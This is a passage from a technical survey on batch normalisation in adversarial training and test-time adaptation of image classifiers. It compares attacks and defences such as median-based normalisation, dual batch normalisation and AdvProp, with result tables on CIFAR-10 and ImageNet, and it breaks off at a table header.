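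The attacker can also try to raise the error on all the benign images. This error rose from 10.7% to 28.0% on CIFAR-10-C with 40 malicious images, and from 47.8% to 79.0% on ImageNet-C with 20.

One partial remedy is to mix in the averages from training, which the attacker cannot alter:

$$\bar\mu = \tau\,\mu_{\mathrm{train}} + (1-\tau)\,\mu_B,$$

and likewise for the variance. With $\tau = 0.6$ and an adversarially trained network, 20 malicious images succeeded about 20% of the time on ImageNet-C, and accuracy on corrupted images hardly suffered. Zhang and Ma's added clean images have a similar effect. At 3:1, the clean images supply three-quarters of the batch mean, as they would with $\tau = 0.75$.

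### Replacing the mean with a median

Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *MedBN*, changed the statistic itself. Their layer subtracts the median $\eta$ of the values in a channel instead of the mean, and divides by the square root of

$$\rho^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (x_i - \eta)^2.$$

A single malicious value can move a mean by any amount, but malicious values that make up less than half of a set cannot move its median outside the range of the benign values. For example, if benign images give the values −1, 0, 0 and 1 and an attacker adds 100, the mean is 20 but the median is still 0. Ordinary batch normalisation turns the benign value of 1 into about −0.48, which a ReLU would set to zero. Using the median instead of the mean turns it into about 0.02, which the ReLU would keep.

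It also becomes very small, because the proof does not cover $\rho^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$\rho^2 = \sigma_B^2 + (\mu_B - \eta)^2,$$

so the divisor is never smaller than in ordinary batch normalisation, and an attacker can still inflate it with extreme values. Park and colleagues tried a median for the spread as well. It defended strongly but cost too much accuracy, so they kept the average.

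They repeated the distribution invading attack with the same batch size. The first two result columns give the success rate of the targeted attack, and the last two give the error without any attack, all in percent.

| Data | Attacker's images out of 200 | Success, mean | Success, median | Error, mean | Error, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 | 83.9 | 19.2 | 14.9 | 15.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 | 91.8 | 2.8 | 40.1 | 40.8 |
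| ImageNet-C | 20 | 97.8 | 0.4 | 66.6 | 69.6 |

Replacing the mean with the median greatly reduced the attack's success, but lowered accuracy by less than 1 point on the two CIFAR datasets and about 3 points on ImageNet-C. Protection weakened as the attacker's share of the batch grew. On CIFAR-10-C, the attack's success rate rose from 7.1% with 10 malicious images to 38.3% with 80, compared with 99.5% for the mean. In small batches of 16 images, about a fifth of them malicious, the attack succeeded 29.1% of the time against the median and 84.6% against the mean.

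The attack aimed at all predictions was harder to stop. Without an attack, the error on CIFAR-10-C was about 15% with either statistic. Under attack, it was 31.0% with the mean and 22.3% with the median, so the median prevented only about half of the increase.

Park and colleagues mainly assumed an attacker who knew about the median and attacked through it. This may have weakened the attack, because a small change to any value other than the median leaves the median unchanged. Most values therefore receive no gradient through the median, which is a form of gradient masking.

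In 2026, *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* showed that an attacker can get round this by crafting malicious images on the original network, where ordinary batch normalisation gives smooth gradients, then submitting them to the network that uses the median. The images also shift the median-based statistics, and the attack still succeeded about 80% of the time. This is the same method used against the rounding defence, with the mean as the smooth replacement for the median.

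The 80% is not directly comparable with Park and colleagues' figures, because the 2026 attack allows perturbations of up to 16/255 and redirects images that carry a trigger, such as a small patch placed in the scene. The victim images are therefore not entirely untouched. However, the attacker knows less than Wu and colleagues' attacker did. It cannot see other users' images, and it knows the network's original parameters but not how later adaptation has changed them. Against five adaptation methods with ordinary batch normalisation, the attack succeeded between 79% and 96% of the time on CIFAR-10-C.

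*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends poisoning attacks to federated systems, in which many clients adapt a model to their own data. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defence that can be added to existing adaptation methods. It is designed for data streams in which malicious inputs may affect both current predictions and later updates.

### One input among the defender's images

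Zhang and Ma's prediction step avoids the shared-batch attack if the operator classifies each input alone among clean training images, because no other user's image then contributes to the statistics. Wu and colleagues exclude single-sample adaptation methods from their study for the same reason, as those methods make each prediction independently.

This does nothing against an attacker who perturbs their own image. Once the clean images are fixed, $f_S(x)$ depends only on $x$, and its gradient includes the effect of $x$ on the batch statistics. The attacker can follow that gradient as with any other classifier. The attacks that lowered accuracy to 51–54% work this way.

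The protection also disappears if the operator classifies many inputs together, whether to save effort or to steady the statistics. In a batch of 100 inputs and 300 clean images, an attacker who controls 99 of the inputs controls just under 25% of the batch. In Wu and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10-C, controlling 20% of the batch was enough to redirect the victim input's classification in 93% of trials.

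Norm-shaped networks should resist attacks better than the networks in those tests because they are adversarially trained. On ImageNet-C, adversarially trained networks withstood small numbers of malicious images much better than ordinary ones, but attacks using 32 malicious images in a batch of 200 (16%) still succeeded more than 70% of the time. An attacker would need to control 64 of the 100 inputs to reach the same share of a 3:1 batch.

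## Separate statistics for clean and adversarial inputs

Dual batch normalisation gives one network two sets of normalisation layers, one for clean images and one for adversarial ones. At inference the network uses stored averages, so an attacker can't change the result for one image by altering others in the same batch. On ImageNet, the second set of layers recovers almost all the robustness that a network loses by training on both kinds of image with a single set. But someone has to choose a set for each input without knowing in advance whether an attacker has altered it.

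### Mixed batches and the cost of clean images

Kurakin and colleagues, who recommended mixed batches on ImageNet, made the adversarial images with a single gradient step towards the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. Training on these batches lowered clean accuracy only slightly, from 78.4% to 77.6%, and raised accuracy under the same one-step attack from 29.5% to 73.9% at a limit of 16 (on the 0–255 scale). But accuracy under an iterated version of the attack was only 1.5%. Training on iterated attacks did not help either, and they suggested that this kind of robustness might need much larger networks.

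Xie and Yuille found that including clean images in adversarial training can also make a network less robust. They trained a 152-layer ResNet on equal numbers of clean and adversarial ImageNet images, using a 30-step PGD attack with a perturbation limit of 16. The network kept 20.9% accuracy under a 2,000-step PGD attack. They then kept the adversarial images in each batch and removed the clean ones a fifth at a time. With no clean images left, accuracy under attack rose to 39.2%.

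Other changes achieved much less. Adversarial logit pairing, which penalises differences between a network's outputs for the clean and adversarial versions of an image, reached 23.0%. Larger networks helped, as Kurakin and colleagues had guessed, but increasing the depth from 152 to 338 layers added only 2.4 points for a network trained on adversarial images alone.

The damage from training on clean images is easy to miss with a short attack. The network with logit pairing kept 48.8% accuracy under 10 PGD steps, more than twice its accuracy under 2,000. Of the three training methods, only the one without clean images gave accuracy that levelled off as the attack grew longer.

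The gain of 18.3 points from removing the clean images could have either of two causes, though. The normalisation statistics no longer mix two kinds of image, and the network no longer has to learn to classify clean ones.

### The two-domain hypothesis

Xie and Yuille attributed the gain to the normalisation statistics. They proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two domains, with distributions that a single mean and variance describe badly. Earlier research had suggested this, because adversarial images produce noisier feature maps than clean ones and several groups had trained classifiers to tell the two apart. Later experiments have cast doubt on the hypothesis, but it led directly to a test that keeps the clean images and separates only the normalisation.

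The method came from a project with a different aim, improving accuracy on ordinary photographs. As Xie, Tan and colleagues set out in *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* (2019), one training step runs as follows:

1. Draw a batch of clean images.
2. Attack them with PGD while the network uses its adversarial normalisation layers.
3. Pass the clean batch through the network with the clean layers, which normalise with that batch's statistics and update their own stored averages.
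4. Pass the adversarial batch through the same network with the adversarial layers, which do the same with their own averages.
5. Add the two losses and update the weights.

The two paths share every convolutional filter and the final classifier, but each has its own stored mean and variance and its own scale and shift parameters. The second set of normalisation layers adds about 0.5% to the parameters of a large ImageNet network.

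In the earlier invented example, the clean values have mean 0 and the adversarial ones mean 1. In a half-and-half batch with one set of statistics, an average clean value normalises to −0.38 and an average adversarial value to 0.38. With separate layers, both normalise to 0, and each group has a variance of 1 after normalisation. The two groups are then on the same scale before the separate scale and shift parameters adjust them and the next filter receives them.

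Unmixed batches cause a mismatch only when clean and adversarial images share one set of stored averages. This arrangement keeps separate averages, so every batch can be all clean or all adversarial, even though that seems to reverse Kurakin and colleagues' advice.

### Results on ImageNet

Xie and Yuille tested the trained network twice, once with each set of layers. The table gives their results in percent, with a dash where they reported no figure.

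| Training images | Layers used at inference | Clean accuracy | 2,000-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Single set | 78.9 | – |
| Adversarial only | Single set | 62.3 | 39.2 |
| Both | Single set | – | 20.9 |
| Both | Clean layers | 79.3 | – |
| Both | Adversarial layers | 64.4 | 38.3 |

Using the adversarial layers, the network came within a point of adversarial-only training, even though it also had to learn from clean images. Separating the normalisation layers recovered 17.4 of the 18.3 points lost, so having to classify clean images as well can explain very little of the loss in accuracy. Group normalisation, which does not use batch statistics, gave a similar 39.0%.

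Separate layers also made the result depend less on a strong training attack. The next table shows accuracy under 2,000-step PGD for networks trained with fewer attack steps.

| PGD steps in training | Both kinds, single set | Both kinds, adversarial layers | Adversarial only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20.9 | 38.3 | 39.2 |
| 20 | 13.6 | 34.1 | 38.2 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 32.8 | 36.8 |
| 5 | 0 | 31.2 | 35.9 |

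Robustness vanished when training used a single set of normalisation layers and a five-step attack. Kurakin and colleagues had used a single set with a one-step attack, which may be why their network failed completely against iterated attacks.

The same filters can serve both clean and adversarial images if they were trained on adversarial ones. Xie and Yuille fine-tuned only the normalisation layers of an adversarially trained network on clean images for a few epochs. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, which is 5.9 points below normal training. Fine-tuning the normalisation layers of a normally trained network on adversarial images gave no robustness.

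When Xie and Yuille lowered the perturbation limit from 16 to 8, however, a network with ordinary batch normalisation stayed robust even though it also trained on clean images. Other researchers had found the same on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Xie and Yuille suggest that weaker attacks and simpler images leave a smaller gap between the two domains. This fits the poor hybrid training result of Sridhar and colleagues, who used CIFAR-10 but with a limit of 16. Zhang and Ma tested batch norm shaping on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8, where mixing the statistics should do the least harm, so their results may not generalise to stronger attacks or more complex images.

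### Choosing the layers at inference

The two best figures in the first table, 79.3% on clean images and 38.3% under attack, come from different settings of the network. To get both, an operator would have to know whether each image was adversarial. Otherwise, the safe choice is to use the adversarial layers for every image, which gives a clean accuracy of 64.4%. That is only about 2 points above adversarial-only training, so most of the apparent benefit is lost.

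Using the clean layers on an adversarial image greatly reduces accuracy. In *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Waseda, Chang and Echizen (2024) tested a ResNet-18 with both kinds of layer on CIFAR-10. It had 87.9% clean accuracy and 52.1% accuracy under 20-step PGD with the adversarial layers, compared with 92.8% and 2.0% with the clean layers.

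A detector could make the choice automatically. Suppose that it wrongly sends 10% of adversarial images to the clean layers and that accuracy on each path matches those figures. Robust accuracy would fall to

$$0.9 \times 52.1 + 0.1 \times 2.0 \approx 47.1.$$

That would be tolerable if the detector's errors were random. But an attacker who knows about the detector can search for a perturbation that makes the image look clean to it and also fools the classifier when it uses the clean normalisation layers.

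Gated batch normalisation uses a softer version of this idea. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Defending Multiple Adversarial Perturbations via Gated Batch Normalization*, gave each normalisation layer four branches. One is for clean images, and the others are for attacks that limit the sum of all pixel changes, their Euclidean length or the largest single change. A small gate network estimates how likely the input is to belong to each group, and the layer outputs the weighted average

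$$\hat{x} = \sum_k g_k\,\hat{x}^{(k)},$$

where $\hat{x}^{(k)}$ is the input as branch $k$ normalises it and $g_k$ is the gate's confidence in that branch. In the invented example, a value of 1.0 normalises to 1 in a clean branch and to 0 in an adversarial one. If the gate is 70% confident that the input is adversarial, the output is 0.3.

Liu and colleagues report gains of 10–20% over earlier defences against several attack types at once, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. Their tests included AutoAttack and gradient-free attacks. One weakness is that the shared filters never learn from the blended outputs that the gate produces at inference, because in training each image goes through the correct branch according to its known source. An attacker can also run PGD through the gate, because the gate's output changes smoothly with the image.

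### AdvProp: keeping only the clean layers

The selection problem disappears if the network always predicts with the same set of layers. Xie, Tan and colleagues designed the two sets for AdvProp, which discards the adversarial layers after training and predicts with the clean ones. AdvProp aims to improve accuracy on ordinary photographs, using adversarial images as extra training data to discourage overfitting.

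AdvProp raised the ImageNet accuracy of EfficientNet-B7, a large image classifier, from 84.5% to 85.2%, and that of the larger EfficientNet-B8 from 84.8% to 85.5%. On ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that are unusually hard to classify, B7 improved from 37.7% to 44.7%. With a ResNet-152, Xie and colleagues found that hybrid training on a single set of layers lowered clean accuracy by 2.0 points, while AdvProp raised it by 0.8.

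The second set of normalisation layers matters less in larger networks. Running clean images through the adversarial layers instead of the clean ones lowered accuracy by 3.4 points in the smallest EfficientNet and by 1.9 points in B7. With hybrid training and a single set of layers, B7 reached 85.1% on ImageNet, 0.1 points below AdvProp. The gap was wider on ImageNet-A, at 40.4% against 44.7% for AdvProp.

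These experiments used perturbation limits of at most 6, compared with Xie and Yuille's 16, and smaller perturbations shift the statistics less. AdvProp also does not appear to defend against deliberate attacks, since Waseda and colleagues measured 2.0% robust accuracy with clean layers in their own network.

### Split normalisation in training only

Waseda and colleagues made the opposite choice and always predict with the layers that trained on adversarial images. That is the same as fixing Xie and Yuille's network on its adversarial layers, which left it with poor clean accuracy. To raise it, Waseda and colleagues use the clean path as a teacher during training. Their loss is

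$$\alpha\,L(f(x'),y) + \beta\,L(f_{\mathrm{aux}}(x),y) + \gamma\,D\big(h(z'),\,\mathrm{sg}(z)\big).$$

Here $x'$ is the adversarial version of $x$, $f$ uses the adversarial layers and $f_{\mathrm{aux}}$ uses the clean ones. The internal representations on the adversarial and clean paths are $z'$ and $z$ respectively, and $D$ measures the distance between them. A small extra network, $h$, predicts $z$ from $z'$. The stop-gradient, $\mathrm{sg}$, treats $z$ as a constant, so training pulls $z'$ towards $z$ without also pulling $z$ towards the corrupted $z'$.

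The table shows how the split layers and the stop-gradient affected accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, before they added $h$.

| Network | Split layers | Stop-gradient | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | No | 82.9 | 46.5 |
| ResNet-18 | No | Yes | 82.5 | 45.2 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | No | 84.4 | 48.0 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | Yes | 85.5 | 49.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | No | No | 86.3 | 41.2 |
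| WideResNet-34-10 | No | Yes | 86.6 | 42.0 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Yes | No | 87.1 | 47.3 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Yes | Yes | 88.3 | 48.0 |

Splitting the normalisation layers improved clean and robust accuracy on both networks, and robust accuracy on the wide network rose by 6 points. So mixed statistics can lower accuracy even on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8, at least when the loss also ties the clean and adversarial representations together.

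With the ResNet-18, the full method reached 87.8% clean accuracy and 49.0% under AutoAttack, compared with 81.3% and 48.5% for TRADES. The wide network, with weights averaged during training, reached 90.1% and 54.0%. Zhang and Ma's network had higher clean accuracy, at 94.2%, and 51% to 53% accuracy under their own attack with batch statistics. But AutoAttack is usually a harder test, and the split network needs no added images at inference. Waseda and colleagues note that the method may not apply directly to transformers, which use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation.

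### Letting the user set the trade-off

An operator who doesn't know whether a particular image is adversarial may still know how likely attacks are. *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) lets them use that knowledge without retraining the network. Hybrid training normally gives the adversarial loss a fixed weight $\lambda$ and the clean loss a weight of $1-\lambda$. This method instead draws $\lambda$ at random for each training image, from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and also gives it to the network as an input. After every normalisation layer, a small network turns $\lambda$ into an extra scale and shift for each channel. The operator can then choose any $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 at inference, with larger values favouring robustness.

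Their first version had one set of normalisation layers and did much worse than networks trained separately for each $\lambda$. To find out why, they compared the stored statistics of ResNet34 networks, each trained at a fixed $\lambda$. The statistics overlapped for all values above 0, but those for $\lambda = 0$ were far from the rest, even from those for 0.1. So they switched to two sets of layers, a clean set for $\lambda = 0$ and another for all values above 0.

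With separate layers for clean and adversarial inputs, a single network trained on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, could be adjusted from 94.4% clean and 62.2% robust accuracy to 97.1% clean and 37.3% robust accuracy. With one set of layers, changing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 had almost no effect: robust accuracy stayed near 62% and clean accuracy below 94%, as if the network had learned only the adversarial images. Wang and colleagues measured robustness with 7-step PGD and also tried 20-step PGD, FGSM and iterated FGSM with momentum, all of which are weaker tests than AutoAttack.

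The setting applies to every input until someone changes it. If an attack comes while the network is set for clean accuracy, the network is less robust to it, so the operator has to anticipate attacks.

### Newer switchable and adjustable networks

Wang and colleagues also built a version that the user can run at full width or with a fraction of its channels. Each width has its own clean and adversarial normalisation layers, so three widths need six sets. But all widths share the final layer that turns features into class scores. *SOLAR* (Tareen, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives each width its own final layer as well.

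On CIFAR-10, with eight widths of a ResNet-34, this raised clean accuracy by up to 4.7 points and robust accuracy by up to 7.7. On SVHN, the largest gains were 1.3 points in clean accuracy and 9.0 in robust accuracy. The narrowest SVHN network, which is only 387 KB, reached at best 94.0% on clean images and 53.1% under attack, compared with 93.4% and 51.5% with a shared final layer. Tareen and colleagues measured robustness only with 7-step PGD and reported the best of several training runs, so the gains may be smaller in a stricter test.

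*UNIFY* (Tareen and Yuan, 2026) switches normalisation layers according to the dataset and uses no adversarial images. Its network has separate normalisation layers and a separate final classifier for each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and shares everything else. One shared ResNet-34 reached accuracies of 99.5%, 94.8%, 96.1%, 80.3% and 67.7% on the five datasets, respectively. It was more accurate than separately trained ResNet-34s on four of them and used 87 MB of memory instead of 428 MB. Across six architectures, the shared networks were more accurate in 21 of 30 comparisons.

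With a single set of normalisation layers, the ResNet-34's accuracy fell to 92.3% on CIFAR-10 and 46.2% on Tiny ImageNet. Part of this drop may come from a mismatch between training and inference, which would weaken it as evidence for separate statistics. Each training batch comes from one dataset, so the network trains with that dataset's statistics but predicts with averages over all five. Wu and Johnson found the same kind of error in their object detector. Choosing the right layers is also much easier here than with adversarial images, because an operator usually knows which task an image belongs to. The operator still has to specify the task, and Tareen and Yuan leave automatic switching to future work.

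Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, replace the choice between two sets of layers with a continuous setting. The user supplies the perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ that they expect an attacker to use. The network converts it into a series of sines and cosines, and a small subnetwork turns these into a scale and shift for each channel:

$$h_c \;\rightarrow\; \big(1+\Gamma_c(\varepsilon)\big)\,h_c + B_c(\varepsilon).$$

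This adjusts the channel values much as the learned parameters of a normalisation layer do, without switching between sets of statistics. The additions increase the parameter count by 4.6%. Each training image has a limit drawn from 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 (on the 0–255 scale), with 0 drawn most often.

On CIFAR-10, an adjustable ResNet-18 of this kind averaged 74.7% accuracy over the five limits when its setting matched the 20-step PGD attack, while a standard network trained only at 8/255 averaged 69.8%. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, however, the specialised network did better, with 31.3% accuracy against 25.3% for the adjustable one. With a wide network, the figures were 37.5% and 24.5%. These results contradict Hou and Liu's claim that their network matches or beats the specialised ones at every limit. Even the specialised ResNet-18 was weak, since Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18s had more than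 48% accuracy under AutoAttack at the same limit. This reversal is also a reason to be cautious about the once-for-all and SOLAR results, which have no AutoAttack figures.

The user of the adjustable network still has to guess the threat level, and a wrong guess can greatly reduce accuracy. With the setting at 0, the ResNet-18 correctly classified 93.9% of clean images but only 11.7% of images attacked with PGD at 8/255. With the setting fixed at 8/255, it correctly classified 87.4% and 45.2%, respectively. Hou and Liu suggest that future versions could estimate the threat level from the input, though this would give an attacker another component to target.

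## Statistics or learned parameters: which produces the robustness?

Dual batch normalisation gives clean and adversarial images separate statistics and separate scale and shift parameters, and the separate parameters contribute more to robustness. Networks with separate parameters and shared statistics are about as robust as networks with full dual layers. Networks with separate statistics and shared parameters are nearly as robust on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation limit of 8/255, but at 16/255 they recover less than half of the lost robustness.

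### What distinguishes the two parts

When a network predicts with stored averages, its statistics and its learned parameters do the same job. A layer with stored mean $\hat\mu$, standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$ outputs

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x-\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}+\beta = m x + b, \qquad m=\frac{\gamma}{\hat\sigma}, \quad b=\beta-\frac{\gamma\hat\mu}{\hat\sigma}.$$

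A layer with mean 1, standard deviation 2, scale 2 and shift 1 returns its input unchanged, and so does one with mean 0, standard deviation 1, scale 1 and shift 0.

Gradient descent adjusts the scale and shift to lower the loss, so it can strengthen a useful channel or turn off a harmful one, whereas the statistics are just averages of the channel's values. Dual layers separate both the statistics and the learned parameters, so Xie and Yuille's comparison of single and dual layers could not show which mattered.

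### Shared statistics on ImageNet

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, trained ResNet-50 networks on clean and adversarial ImageNet images, with perturbations limited to 4/255. With ordinary batch normalisation, robust accuracy fell almost to zero by the end of training. With dual layers, it ended above 34%. It was about the same when clean and adversarial images shared statistics but had separate scale and shift parameters.

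The shared-statistics network also normalised adversarial images with the stored averages even during training, which removes a mismatch between training and inference. Xie and Yuille gained about 3 points by using stored averages late in training, so this could explain a little of the recovery but is unlikely to explain all of it.

Layer and group normalisation never combine statistics from different images, so they provide a cleaner test. With a single set of scale and shift parameters, the robust accuracy of networks with these layers was unstable and also fell almost to zero. Separate parameters restored it, so mixed statistics do not fully explain the problem. Xie and Yuille had measured 39.0% with group normalisation and a single set of parameters. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the attacks, because Xie and Yuille's attack succeeded only if the network predicted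 a randomly chosen wrong class, while their own counted any error as a success.

Separate parameters outside the normalisation layers can provide about as much robustness as those within them. Rebuffi and colleagues also trained a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and uses layer normalisation. With all parameters shared, it had 82.4% clean accuracy and no robustness. Separate scales and shifts, which added 38,000 parameters to a network of 86 million, gave 50.0% accuracy under 40-step PGD when the network used the adversarial set. A separate classification token, a learned vector of 768 numbers processed alongside the patches, gave 49.9%. Training on adversarial images alone gave 56.2%.

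The final classifier in this network does not read the token, so the token can affect the prediction only by changing how the network processes the patches. Switching tokens still changed clean accuracy from 83.6% to 77.7% and robust accuracy from almost zero to about 50%. When Rebuffi and colleagues gave the clean loss slightly less weight, the network kept 49.6% accuracy under a harder test that combined AutoAttack with another strong attack, compared with 54.2% for adversarial-only training.

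An operator can also blend the two tokens. An equal mixture had 81.5% clean accuracy, between the 78.3% and 83.8% of the two pure settings, and robustness changed smoothly as the mixture changed. Averaging the weights of two separate networks, one trained normally and one adversarially, gave only 0.14% clean accuracy. Blending the tokens probably works because the two settings share nearly all their weights. Rebuffi and colleagues have no theory of why so few parameters make such a difference.

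### Separating each part on CIFAR-10

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested both halves of the change. They trained ResNet18 networks on CIFAR-10 with equal weight on the clean and adversarial losses. One network had separate parameters but normalised both kinds of image with mixed statistics, and another had separate statistics but a single set of parameters. The results at 8/255, in percent, were:

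| Layers | Set used at inference | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | – | 88.06 | 49.75 | 7.03 |
| Dual layers | Adversarial | 82.77 | 51.33 | 46.19 |
| Dual layers | Clean | 94.91 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| Separate parameters only | Adversarial | 81.86 | 50.99 | 44.63 |
| Separate parameters only | Clean | 94.74 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Separate statistics only | Adversarial | 85.49 | 49.39 | 42.96 |
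| Separate statistics only | Clean | 89.22 | 49.48 | 42.95 |

Under AutoAttack, dual layers improved on the single layer by 39 points. Separate parameters alone recovered 96% of that gain and separate statistics alone recovered 92%, so either change was enough to produce nearly all of it.

At 16/255 the two changes were no longer equivalent:

| Layers | Set used at inference | Clean | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
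|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layer | – | 93.70 | 29.86 | 0.48 |
| Dual layers | Adversarial | 61.84 | 31.67 | 23.14 |
| Separate parameters only | Adversarial | 60.02 | 30.89 | 23.43 |
| Separate statistics only | Adversarial | 55.91 | 21.92 | 10.64 |
| Separate statistics only | Clean | 86.35 | 1.08 | 0.00 |

Separate parameters did as well as full dual layers, while separate statistics recovered only 45% of the gain. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because training at 16/255 is much harder.

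At 8/255, the single layer scored 49.75% under 10-step PGD, less than 2 points below dual layers, but 7.03% under AutoAttack. Testing only with short PGD attacks would miss this failure and suggest that dual layers hardly matter.

One possible explanation is that the single-layer network learns to recognise images made by the PGD attack it trains on, then classifies those images with robust features and everything else with fragile ones. Its clean accuracy of 93.70% at 16/255 is consistent with this, being close to the 94.0% of a normally trained ResNet18. Normalising the two kinds of image together would make recognition easier because it preserves the difference between their means. Normalising them separately removes that difference, but at 16/255 the larger perturbations may still make the PGD images recognisable in other ways. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

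Hybrid training with a single layer can fail in different ways. Sridhar and colleagues' ResNet18, also trained at 16/255, kept some robustness but lost much of its clean accuracy. The result evidently depends heavily on the details of training, perhaps including how the program groups images into batches.

### Normalising with the other kind's statistics

Zhang and colleagues tested whether adversarial images need their own normalisation statistics, first in adversarial-only training. In what they call cross-normalisation, they passed clean images through the network at each step only to compute each layer's mean and variance, normalised the adversarial images with these, and updated the weights using the adversarial loss alone. Accuracy under 10-step PGD was about the same as with adversarial statistics, though it should have dropped if adversarial images needed their own.

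They then swapped the statistics in hybrid training with dual layers, so that clean images used adversarial statistics and adversarial images used clean ones. At 16/255, the swapped network had 59.6% clean accuracy and 22.4% under AutoAttack, compared with 61.8% and 22.5% for ordinary dual layers. (Zhang and colleagues give the AutoAttack figure for ordinary dual layers as 22.51% in some comparisons and 23.14% in others.) A network can therefore learn to be robust with either kind of statistics, as long as it uses them consistently.

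Zhang and colleagues took a trained dual-layer network and paired its adversarial parameters with the stored statistics of the clean layers. Accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 fell from 46.19% to 9.16%. But when they recomputed the clean statistics by passing clean images through the network with its adversarial parameters, accuracy was 46.55%. With the clean parameters, robust accuracy stayed at zero whichever images they used to recompute the statistics.

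The first swap fails because each layer's statistics depend on the parameters of the layers before it. Statistics collected with the clean parameters therefore don't match the activations that the network produces with the adversarial parameters. The statistics need to fit the network's parameters, but it makes little difference whether they are computed from clean or adversarial images.

### The flaw in the plots of domain difference

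The same dependence undermines a main piece of evidence for the two-domain hypothesis. Xie and Yuille plotted the stored means and variances of the clean and adversarial layers for 20 channels and found large differences. They noted that both kinds of image passed through the same convolutional filters. But the images also passed through different scale and shift parameters, which can produce such differences by themselves.

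For example, suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 after normalisation, and the next filter copies the scaled and shifted result unchanged. If the scale is 1 and the shift is 0, the following normalisation layer records mean 0 and variance 1. If the scale is 2 and the shift is 1, it records mean 1 and variance 4. The two sets of statistics look as if they came from different domains, even if the photographs are identical.

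Zhang and colleagues repeated the plot with the parameters held fixed. Clean and adversarial images then gave very similar statistics, whereas passing the same images through different parameters gave very different ones. They also measured the gap between clean and adversarial statistics using the adversarial parameters, and it was close to zero in every layer. This choice of parameters somewhat favours their case, since training had adjusted them to cope with adversarial images.

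Another comparison used a ResNet18 trained only on clean images. Random noise of up to 16/255 shifted the statistics about as much as adversarial perturbations of the same size. Accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6% under the noise, but to zero under the attack. The size of the shift therefore can't explain why adversarial images are so damaging. Adversarial images might still differ in ways that a channel's mean and variance do not capture, but normalising with separate statistics would not correct those differences.

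Other evidence for mixed statistics has a similar weakness. Wang and colleagues, who proposed removing batch normalisation, compared the statistics of two ResNet26 networks, one trained on clean images and the other on adversarial ones, so all the weights differed as well as the images. The comparison that led to separate layers in once-for-all adversarial training has the same problem, because it used a different network for each weighting of the loss.

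### Two tasks instead of two domains

Zhang and colleagues propose that hybrid training gives a network two tasks, classifying clean images accurately and resisting attacks. The tasks conflict because features that help with one can hurt the other. Separate parameters help by letting the network do each task differently. On this view, the location of the separate parameters should not matter much, and other ways of reducing the conflict should work too.

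To test the first prediction, they shared all the normalisation layers and gave clean and adversarial images separate final classifiers. At 16/255, the adversarial classifier reached 16.5% accuracy under AutoAttack, 6 points below dual layers but far above the single layer's 0.48%. Rebuffi and colleagues' results with classification tokens support the same prediction.

For the second, they kept a single layer and a single classifier but added a penalty for giving different predictions on the clean and adversarial versions of an image. If the network assigns probabilities $p_k$ to the classes for one version and $q_k$ for the other, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

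$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{q_k}.$$

It is zero when the predictions agree. For two classes with $p = (0.9, 0.1)$ and $q = (0.5, 0.5)$ it is about 0.37.

At a perturbation size of 16/255, the added loss raised accuracy under AutoAttack with a single set of normalisation layers from 0.48% to 23.60%, slightly above the result with dual layers. Clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 68.9%, but was still 7 points higher than with the adversarial set of dual layers. Clean and adversarial statistics were mixed throughout, so mixing them does not by itself prevent a network from becoming robust. TRADES uses a similar penalty, which may be why it works with a single set of normalisation layers.

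Experiments with other kinds of normalisation also support the two-task view, though less clearly. The table gives percentage accuracy under AutoAttack at 16/255, using the more robust set where there are two.

| Network and normalisation | One set of parameters | Two sets of parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, layer | 11.8 | 16.9 |
| ResNet18, group | 14.5 | 18.3 |
| ResNet18, instance | 1.2 | 16.1 |
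| Vision transformer, layer | 1.8 | 12.4 |

A second set of parameters helped with each of these methods, even though none of them uses batch statistics. But with a single set, layer and group normalisation kept the ResNet much more robust than batch normalisation did, so mixed batch statistics may still have made the failure worse.

The results at 8/255 also weaken the two-task hypothesis. Separate statistics add no trainable parameters, yet they raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 7.03% to 42.96%. A lack of separate parameters for two tasks therefore can't fully explain why the single layer failed at that limit.

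### What the normalisation layers can do alone

Retuning only the normalisation layers of a trained network shows how much those layers can achieve while the filters stay fixed. Walter and colleagues did this with an ordinarily trained ResNet20 on CIFAR-10, where the scale and shift values make up 0.15% of the network's parameters. They used adversarial images with perturbations limited to 8/255 and measured robustness with AutoAttack on 1,000 test images.

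| What they trained or updated | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
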